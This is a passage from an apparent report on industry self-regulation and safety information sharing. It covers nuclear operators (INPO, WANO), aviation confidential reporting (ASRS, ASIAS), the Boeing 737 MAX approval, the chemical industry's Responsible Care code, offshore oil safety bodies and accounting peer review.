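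According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the majority reasoned that the government mainly needs information to be reliable when a company must supply it, but also needs the company to keep supplying it when it does so by choice. INPO could have responded to publication by giving the NRC nothing beyond what the law required.

Ginsburg dissented with three colleagues and would have kept the old test for both kinds of information. The objection to the new rule is that it lets a company's habit of keeping something secret justify keeping it secret. It also lets an agency and an industry avoid publicity together. The NRC could have ordered the companies to provide much of this information, and someone would then have had to show that publication would do harm. Because the companies provided it voluntarily, the agency avoided that burden. The majority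 replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way would release the most information. That may be the right reading of the law, but it leaves the decision to the agency and the companies, which have the least reason to want publicity.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, as the U.S. Department of Justice later reported. In a separate case in 2019, the Court went further and dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, which made it easier for companies to protect even information they must supply.

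Federal rules require operators of American plants to report certain events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. The public can't see INPO's fuller analysis or most of the smaller faults that plants tell one another about. Outsiders can therefore learn that a pump failed, but can't easily find out whether INPO had warned the plant about that pump two years earlier.

### The world association

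In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Here too there had been a warning. Tests at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which is meant to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers had not fixed the fault, and Chernobyl's operating instructions did not mention it.

Three years after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main office is in London, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, among other places. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, recalled in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that its first programme was the exchange of event reports.

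WANO's system resembles INPO's. All members must report events that meet its criteria. After a major event, WANO issues recommendations that members must carry out, and its peer reviewers, who often come from another country, check that they have. WANO also reviews new reactors before they receive their first fuel. The reviewers watch the crew respond to simulated accidents, and WANO tells the owner to correct any shortcomings before loading the fuel or starting the reactor, since repairs are easier before anything is radioactive.

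Getting members to report is harder. Prozesky said in 2017 that WANO still occasionally saw "silent" units, reactors that had reported no events for a year. WANO responds by examining a silent unit's reporting culture and trying to improve it, which suggests that it sees the silence as a failure to report.

If a reactor averages five reportable events a year, it has less than a 1% chance of a year with none, so a reactor that reports nothing is easy to spot. It is much harder to notice one that reports four harmless faults and leaves out an embarrassing fifth. Reviewers on site might find the missing event in the plant's records, but between visits the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) depends on what the plant chooses to send.

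Manufacturers are another gap. Prozesky said WANO had no suppliers as members and could influence them only through the companies that buy and run the plants. A manufacturer that knew about a dangerous fault, as Babcock & Wilcox did in 1978, would have no duty to tell WANO. Prozesky was encouraging operators to get vendors and builders to be more open about problems during construction.

### What changed after Fukushima

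On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its electricity supply, including nearly all its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tepco, belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviewers at that time concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive an extreme flood, so a well-run plant could have passed a review even if its sea wall was too low.

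Operators also had a warning about floods more than 11 years before the Fukushima accident. In December 1999 a storm sent water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. French plants strengthened their flood protection afterwards, and Tepco had time to learn the same lesson.

Prozesky said some people in the industry also complained after Fukushima that WANO ran its programmes inconsistently across regions. WANO made its London office responsible for holding the regional centres to a common standard. WANO also began what he called "design-informed" reviews, which look for improvements in light of how a particular plant is built.

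WANO's reviews also became more frequent after Fukushima. In the 2000s an American station had one about every six years, with INPO's own evaluations in between. WANO then moved towards one every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews companies' head offices, every six years according to Prozesky, because managers there decide how much a plant can spend on repairs. WANO has been deciding which reviews by other bodies, such as INPO and the International Atomic Energy Agency, it can accept as equivalent, so that several teams don't do the same work.

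The other main reform was a confidential numerical score for the plant, which WANO now gives the member's chief executive after each review. INPO's grades work partly because all the American chief executives see them together once a year, whereas WANO gives each score to one chief executive, who can ignore it. Prozesky said he would like to see chief executives discussing their ratings with one another, which suggests that many weren't. A worldwide version of INPO's annual meeting would be hard to arrange, because some of WANO's members are state companies and a bad grade could embarrass a government as well as a manager. WANO also has no global regulator or single insurer behind it, whereas INPO has the NRC and the industry's mutual insurer.

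In 2017, Prozesky worried that low earnings in the electricity market in a few countries were weakening operators' resolve to finish some of the safety work begun after Fukushima. He also expected nuclear power to grow in countries with little nuclear experience, where WANO would need more reviewers but have fewer local experts to borrow.

### The Moscow centre and the war in Ukraine

WANO's founders assumed that operators could cooperate on safety even if their governments were enemies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested that assumption. WANO's Moscow centre had served both Ukraine's nuclear company, Energoatom, and Russia's state company, Rosatom. In March Russian troops seized Energoatom's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, and later that year Russia put Rosatom in charge of it.

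In a peer evaluation, a plant shows visitors its weak points. While Russian forces were attacking Ukraine's electricity grid, Energoatom could not reasonably do that for engineers from a company that was operating a captured Energoatom plant. Even an event report about a faulty transformer or a shortage of spare parts might have military value.

A WANO member can work with a different regional centre, but Energoatom would lose many of the people best able to spot a fault if it excluded Russian reviewers. The reactors it runs in Ukraine are Soviet designs, and Russia has more experience of running them than any other country. Energoatom could replace some of that knowledge with reviewers from the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria or Finland, which run reactors of the same family.

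## Confidential error reporting in aviation

American airlines ran into the problem of unshared warnings a few years before the nuclear industry did. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain about 25 miles short of the runway. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

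*Boeing 727-231*, an accident history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, explains the mistake. A controller told the TWA crew that they were "cleared" for the approach when they were still 44 miles from the airport. The captain took this to mean that they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the lowest altitude on his chart's side view, which covered only the last six miles. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were crossing. The captain noticed this figure during the descent, but the crew discussed it and decided that the clearance overrode it. They also wrongly believed that the controller was watching them on radar.

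The United pilots had realised their mistake after landing and reported it through their company's new internal programme. United then sent all its pilots a notice, which TWA's pilots never saw, warning that the words "cleared for the approach" generally "put the flight crew on their own" and that crews should check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

United had also spoken to FAA staff in the Dulles control tower, who agreed to give future clearances only when a plane was about 30 miles out, and to watch it on radar unless they had more urgent work. United saw no need to recommend anything to the rest of the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) says that the FAA "was notified", which is true of the tower staff, but their agreement didn't protect flight 514. The FAA believes that a wider warning might have prevented the crash, which is plausible, though accident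 investigators also criticised the FAA for having known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms.

### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA announced a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Pilots had a reason to avoid it, because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

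The FAA provides most of the money and the protection from penalties, while NASA runs the system. A committee drawn from across the aviation community advises NASA. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper written about 25 years after the system opened, gives the committee much of the credit for persuading unions and their members to take part. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. They therefore know the work but, unlike the borrowed engineers on an INPO team, have no industry job to return to.

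### What happens to one report

A pilot who mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet too high and passes close to another plane can report the event to NASA on a paper or online form. If she wants protection from a penalty, she must file within 10 days of the mistake, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protections she receives for reporting.

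Unless a crime or an accident was involved, the FAA can't use a pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. If it learns of the mistake in another way, for example from radar records, it can investigate and formally find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. This waiver of penalties applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found her guilty of another violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she isn't competent to fly. A pilot who deliberately skipped a required check would lose the waiver, but the FAA still couldn't use her report against her.

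NASA asks people not to use its reporting system for accidents or crimes, and it sends any such reports to the authorities with the names attached. The system is therefore mainly for near misses and hazards.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. They choose some for fuller analysis, and may telephone the reporter to ask about things a form can't easily capture, such as why an instruction was confusing. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved.

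The pilot's name and address are on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to her. NASA keeps no copy and later destroys the original report, so the strip is her proof that she filed on time. The promise of confidentiality is unusually strong because NASA has no name to give a court or an employer. But analysts also can't call her again if a later accident makes her report look more important. According to the FAA, NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality as of 2021.

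If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to someone who can fix it. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to discover that its chart for pilots and its chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. The FAA arranged to correct the charts.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In the system's first three months, NASA received 1,464 reports, sent 130 alerts and got replies about 108 of them, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The rate fell from about one alert for every 11 reports to about one for every 250. Perhaps early reporters described hazards that had annoyed them for years, while many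 of today's reports concern slips that no airport or chart office could correct. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can read about a mistake at another.

### How airlines pool their own data

Airlines also collect reports from their staff through the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began in 1997. An employee reports a mistake to a partnership of the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The partners aim to correct the problem without punishing the employee, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. Many airlines also routinely study data from their planes' recorders under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. If the data show that a plane descended too fast, the pilot's report can explain why.

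These programmes had the same weakness as United's in 1974, because an airline could keep what it learned to itself. NASA's paper on the case for confidential reporting warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor, and that worries about legal liability can distort its investigations. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, complained of "inconsistent use and potential abuse" of the action programme, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, and wanted a central database so that the FAA could look for trends.

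In 2007 the FAA and seven airlines began to pool such data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It now has agreements with more than 220 operators of airliners, private aircraft and helicopters. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, looks after the airlines' data with the identifying details removed. In the 2008 design, which the Flight Safety Foundation described, the data stayed on separate private and government servers. Analysts could query all the servers at once and get combined results, so an airline could compare itself with the industry without showing its files to rivals.

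MITRE is neutral among the airlines because it doesn't fly passengers. It is less clearly independent of the regulator, the FAA, which chose it for the job. MITRE says the two had already worked together for decades. Airlines might reasonably worry about that, but the agreements on how MITRE may use the data seem to have reassured most of them.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies founded in the late 1990s, uses the pooled data in its work. Suppose that each of ten airlines gets three terrain warnings a year on the approach to the same airport. One airline might blame its own pilots, but 30 warnings across ten airlines suggest that the approach itself is badly designed. The team's members look for the cause, compare remedies by their likely effect and cost, and agree on which to adopt. They might redraw the approach or change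 how airlines train for it. Analysts can then check whether the warnings become rarer. An article published by the GAJSC, a similar group for private flying, attributes the wide acceptance of the team's measures to their basis in data and to the airlines' commitments to carry them out. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation's voluntary schemes for its advice to AI companies.

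Confidentiality also limits what safety inspectors can see. By September 2020 the pool held data from 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of air carrier operations by the FAA's count. But the FAA still didn't give its own inspectors access to the national trends, according to an inspector general's review reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The same office's 2013 report, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, had already criticised the inspectors' limited access. An inspector who saw an airline's planes landing too fast would want to know whether other airlines had the same problem. A national trend doesn't name any airline, so withholding it from inspectors does little to protect airlines, except perhaps at an airport where one of them operates most of the flights.

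### Illustration: five companies and one fault

Suppose a hidden fault has a 10% chance of appearing at any one company in a year, independently of what happens at the others. The chance that it appears at none of five companies is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that it appears at one or more of them is about 41%. If the five share everything, each company is about four times as likely to learn of the fault that year as it would be on its own.

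The gain is smaller if the faults are correlated, meaning that they tend to appear at several companies together. If the fault always appears at all five companies or at none, the chance that at least one sees it is only 10%, the same as for one company alone. If instead there is a 5% chance of a shared cause, such as a bad software update, that exposes the fault everywhere at once, and separate causes make up the rest of each company's 10%, the chance that at least one of the five sees the fault is about 28%.

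Withheld reports also lower the chance that a fault reaches the pool. If the faults are independent but each company reports only half of what it sees, each has a 5% chance of reporting the fault, and the chance that at least one does is 23%. If only one company reports, and it reports everything it sees, the chance is back to 10%.

Pooling incident reports works best when companies face the same hazard at different times. United and TWA flew the same approach six weeks apart, which left time for United to warn TWA.

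### Why more reports don't mean more danger

The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet and there were fewer flights to report on. Over the longer run, reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the program's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, though nobody believes the danger rose in proportion.

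The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. If people report 20% of 1,000 events one year and 30% of 800 events the next, the number of reports rises from 200 to 240 even though fewer events happened. Accident rates mostly avoid this problem because accidents are hard to hide and the law requires operators to report them. Statisticians calculate the rate by dividing the number of accidents by the number of flights or hours flown.

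Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter companies, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's possible explanations included winter weather and holiday traffic in January, better safety, and a drop in participation (AIN, 2025). AIN, an aviation news service, thought a drop in participation might be more likely, because other reporting systems were still busy. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the lower numbers encouraging but planned to check for "reporting fatigue". No one can tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

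Surveys show that many pilots don't report everything they should. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier survey in Australia. A "just culture" is one in which an employer doesn't punish honest mistakes. Among the European pilots, 84% trusted their airline to have one, and 33% said they had at some point failed to report safety information or had reported less than they should. Among the Australians, the figures were 57% and 53% respectively. This fits the idea that trust leads to reporting, but the two groups differed in more than trust, and pilots who conceal mistakes may also avoid questionnaires.

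The missing reports probably aren't a random selection, either. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots, found that the number of reports varied with the type of error, and that opportunities to learn were especially scarce for incidents that began with a pilot's poor decision. The TWA crew made this kind of error when they saw the right altitude but persuaded themselves to disregard it. Pilots may find it easier to admit pressing the wrong button than thinking about a problem and getting it wrong.

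NASA warns users of its public database, *ASRS Database Online*, that it doesn't verify the reports in it. Researchers can use the reports to learn how a certain mistake happens, but not how often.

The reports are still useful despite these limits. The nuclear regulator once considered a similar system for power plants and hired the Aerospace Corporation to assess NASA's. The company found it successful, fairly cheap and acceptable to nearly everyone in aviation. NASA says its reports helped bring about the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during the riskiest parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

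It is hard to tell how much confidential reports improved safety, because they arrived in the same years as several other remedies. After flight 514 crashed, the FAA ordered airlines to install an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, gave controllers an automatic alert for planes that fly too low, and changed how controllers clear planes to land. Crashes in which a working plane hits the ground under its crew's control later fell from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The FAA gives much of the credit to the alarm, though confidential reports may also have helped. The effect of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team is similarly uncertain. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% in the team's first decade, but planes and their warning equipment were also improving during that time.

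Sometimes evidence of a danger exists and nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 that the government already had before the collision. It found 85 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other.

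### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most voluntary reports come from people who fly, guide or maintain aircraft. When a new aircraft is being designed, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own engineers to approve parts of the design on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft better. At Boeing, these engineers acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

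The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upward. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots lost control both times, and the crashes killed 346 people.

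American pilots used the confidential system to complain about the Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes. The Dallas Morning News found that one captain had told NASA in November 2018 that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA could pass on such complaints, but it couldn't test or ground the aircraft.

In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee published the final report of its investigation into how the MAX was approved. The committee had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees the company had authorised to act for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.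 Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes, and the FAA might have approved the software even if all these employees had felt free to speak. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA about training, had deceived the agency about how MCAS worked. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own experts at Boeing's request. Still, the authorised employees were supposed to oversee the company from inside on the FAA's behalf, and many of them thought they could face consequences for being candid. Unlike a pilot who writes to NASA, they couldn't do this part of their job anonymously.

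In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit to give their ordinary managers less control over them. In February 2024 an expert panel that reviewed the changes for the FAA found that they had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish these employees through their pay or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

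## Industry codes in chemicals and offshore oil

Under Responsible Care, the code American chemical companies adopted in 1989, each company assessed itself and reported to the industry's trade association. The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA at least had to answer to a regulator.

Canadian companies launched the first version of the code in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell chemical companies apart. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, therefore made the code a condition of membership.

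### What members promised

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning with neighbouring communities. The codes prescribed practices without setting the results firms had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each chose its own target, so a firm could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

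Each firm sent the association an annual progress report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but a decade later it hadn't expelled any for doing so. It had begun offering to help members that seemed slow, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

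Nuclear operators face visiting inspectors, an insurer that reads the inspectors' grades and a regulator that can close a plant. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, borrowed mainly peer pressure from the nuclear model. The industry's trade association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could press lagging ones to improve, and it considered embarrassment its best tool. But there were no inspections, so the figures that might embarrass executives came from their own companies.

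### Did members clean up faster?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with outsiders using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that American factories must report. The study followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

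King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each narrow branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This kept a plant from looking badly run just because it was large or made an unavoidably dirty product. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

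Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was about 0.045 standard deviations a year, which is small compared with the usual changes in a firm's score but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is clearer in total emissions. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about two for members. Members made their reductions while the whole industry was getting cleaner, with its toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the period.

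When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself between 1990 and 1996, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left during those years, and most members belonged throughout. A comparison of total emissions that started in 1987, before the code existed, could use all the members, and the shortfall remained when each firm was compared only with itself. However, that comparison had only three earlier years of data, and King and Lenox had to estimate plant sizes for those years.

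Other explanations are less damaging to the code. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were. The code may also have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms outside it, so that comparing the two groups understates its benefits. The study measured pollution, not accidents, so it can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. It is good evidence that the code didn't speed up its members' pollution cuts, but weaker evidence that it slowed them.

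A smaller 1995 study of 16 facilities, which King and Lenox cite, found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. Both results could easily be true, because a code that nobody enforces can help managers who want to improve without affecting those who don't.

### Why poor performers gain most from joining

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than comparable firms or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Why dirty firms would join is less obvious.

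Suppose outsiders can't see how well a firm runs its plants, but can see whether it has signed the code. Membership is worth more to a badly run firm, which is more likely to face a lawsuit and can point to the code in its defence. Say it is worth $5 million a year to a badly run firm and $2 million to a well-run one. Following the code properly would cost the badly run firm $10 million, but the well-run firm only $1 million, because it already does most of what the code requires.

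If inspectors check and the association expels firms that don't comply, only the clean firm will join, and membership will be a reliable sign of a well-run company. If nobody checks, both firms will join, because membership costs only the dues and paperwork, say $500,000. The dirty firm will gain $4.5 million and the clean firm $1.5 million. Once outsiders realise that dirty firms can join too, membership becomes less valuable, and clean firms have less reason to stay.

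Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both it and moral hazard, which here means that a firm makes less effort once membership protects it from criticism. Adverse selection could explain why members were dirtier to begin with, but not why they improved more slowly, because dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones the following year. Explaining members' slower improvement would also require something like moral hazard.

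The evidence for adverse selection is also weaker than the 1990 figures suggest. The association traces its origins to 1872, and many of its members had presumably joined for its lobbying, long before it imposed the code. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were somewhat dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and King and Lenox saw no sign of dirty companies rushing to join.

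### What outside checks added

The industry later tightened the programme. According to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King has since said that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), he concludes that successful programmes in various industries often use third parties to check compliance, and that they also have campaigners or the threat of regulation behind them.

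This is a pattern across programmes, and it doesn't measure the effect of certification on chemical plants. Certification should reduce adverse selection, because a dirty firm can no longer join just by filling in a form. But an auditor who certifies a management system mainly checks that the firm sets targets and follows its own procedures. A firm can pass with unambitious targets, so even a very thorough audit could fail to correct the old weakness of the codes.

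King and Lenox thought that INPO had done better partly because its member companies were fewer, competed less, and faced a regulator that could punish them. They also noted that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can also improve with good publicity. They suggested that a code like this needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and impose sanctions. Their study depended on a good public record of emissions, which few industries have.

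### An INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. More than four million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster thought the problem went well beyond BP. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, it noted that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both.

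The commission recommended stronger government regulation and a safety institute created by the oil companies. Permanent staff and experts on loan from the companies would audit drilling operations. Company leaders would compare safety records at annual meetings, and each company might have to report its audit scores to its own board and its insurers. The commission borrowed all of these features from INPO.

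The commission also proposed a check that INPO lacks. After five years, an independent third party would audit the institute and judge whether it had made drilling safer. If it had, the regulator might require any company that wanted to drill to join.

The commission knew that inspecting the offshore oil industry would be harder than inspecting nuclear power. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between wells with different geology. Oil companies also range from multinationals to small independents. Michael Bromwich, who then ran the offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want inspectors to see technology they were keeping from competitors. The institute would also have too many sites to inspect at once, so the commission suggested starting with the riskiest, such as those in very deep water.

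### The trouble with the lobbying association

The commission insisted that the new safety institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API had long written the industry's technical standards, which made it the obvious candidate to house the institute, but it is also the industry's main lobbyist.

Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. API sets standards by consensus, so companies with poor practices have a say in how demanding they are. The Interior Department then turned many of these standards into federal regulations, which made those regulations weak too.

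API had also resisted a proposed rule requiring every offshore company to adopt a full safety management system, a written set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea. API had opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks. A safety body within API might therefore have had to tell members to do things that API was lobbying the government not to require.

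### The Center for Offshore Safety

API set up the Center for Offshore Safety anyway. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, repeated the call for an independent organisation with no lobbying role. They suggested separating the centre from API and requiring everyone who works offshore to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Membership would have had to cover about 75 operating companies, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors. The centre still appears on API's website.

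After the spill, the Interior Department finally made safety management systems compulsory. Operators hire outside firms to audit these systems, and the reports go to the regulator. The centre publishes the audit protocols, and the federal rule, eCFR's *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S*, incorporates several of the centre's documents. A body created by the industry's lobbyist is therefore again supplying material for federal regulations, a practice the commission had criticised. But the rule also adopts an API standard that the commission considered a reasonable starting point.

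The audits find serious problems. A 2024 analysis by the regulator, BSEE, of 50 reports from the fourth round of audits traced most of the deficiencies to four areas: hazard analysis, contractor management and safe working practices, operating procedures, and the soundness of equipment. It linked these deficiencies to injuries, damaged facilities and pollution. The government sees more of these audits than of INPO's evaluations. But commercial auditors have replaced engineers on loan from rival companies, so the companies don't learn from one another's plants in the same way.

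The centre is also missing many of the companies it was meant to influence. The industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits it with strengthening safety management and spreading good practice, but notes that only two drilling contractors belong. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon, is not one of them. Cox, the operator with by far the most violations in 2024, was not a member either. A nuclear operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, but offshore companies can evidently do business without joining the centre.

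In offshore oil, some of the worst performers stay out of the safety centre, which is almost the reverse of the selection problem in chemicals. The centre is little known, so membership probably does less for a company's public image than Responsible Care did, and poor performers have less to gain from joining.

The absences distort the centre's statistics. Its members did 78% of the work in American waters in 2024, but its reports counted only three of the 12 workplace deaths from 2020 to 2024, according to the blog. At least six of the nine missing deaths happened at non-members' facilities, four of them in one helicopter crash. Another of the nine happened in 2024 during work for a member, so gaps in membership don't explain every omission. There were too few deaths to show whether members are safer than non-members.

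### SafeOCS

A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, a survey of its crew found that 46% thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Offshore oil has also had a confidential reporting system, SafeOCS, since 2013. The offshore safety regulator sponsors it, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) operates it independently. Like NASA in aviation, BTS collects the reports but has no power to punish the people who send them.

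Federal law bars BTS from releasing the data, and no government agency may demand a copy of anyone's report, according to BTS. The statute therefore gives oil companies the kind of protection that INPO and the NRC spent eight years defending in court.

BTS first designed SafeOCS for individual workers who wanted to report a near miss. In 2015 BTS expected at most about 730 reports a year, half as many as NASA's system had received in its first three months. SafeOCS now also gathers data from companies, which BTS combines and shares with the industry. Companies must report failures of the equipment that controls wells or prevents pollution, whether or not they belong to the Center for Offshore Safety. SafeOCS is also an independent collector of reports on near misses and other safety events, but reporting these is still voluntary. Bud's Offshore Energy argues that offshore reporting needs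 both an independent collector and compulsory participation.

The regulator behind both the audits and SafeOCS has also changed. The commission had wanted separate offices for policing offshore safety and leasing the seabed to oil companies, so that safety officials would be independent. By August 2026 the government had merged its safety and leasing bureaus into a single agency, according to MMA's *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). The offshore industry has no equivalent of INPO to maintain pressure for safety if the new agency puts leasing first.

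## Accounting firms that reviewed their rivals

American audit firms also inspected one another for about 25 years. Unlike INPO, they made the results public, so a company choosing an auditor could read another firm's conclusions about each candidate.

The programme grew out of accounting scandals in the 1970s. Congress was considering a law to put auditors under an outside regulator, and the profession offered to regulate itself instead. In 1977 its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), created a section for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, members had to undergo a peer evaluation, which the profession called a "peer review". The reviews became compulsory for auditors of listed companies in 1988, and firms with only private clients could volunteer.

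### Who reviewed whom

For its review, a firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, turn to an association of accounting firms it belonged to, or pick another audit firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003. The reviewed firm had picked another firm in 914 of them and had used an AICPA team in only 14. The AICPA didn't let two firms review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so.

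The reviewers mainly examined how a firm controlled the quality of its work. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. They might check, for example, whether a second partner had gone over an audit or whether the firm kept a list of companies in which its staff couldn't invest. They didn't repeat the audits, so critics argued that a firm could hide poor work behind tidy paperwork. The AICPA also barred reviewers from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, though such audits are probably among the most likely to have gone wrong.

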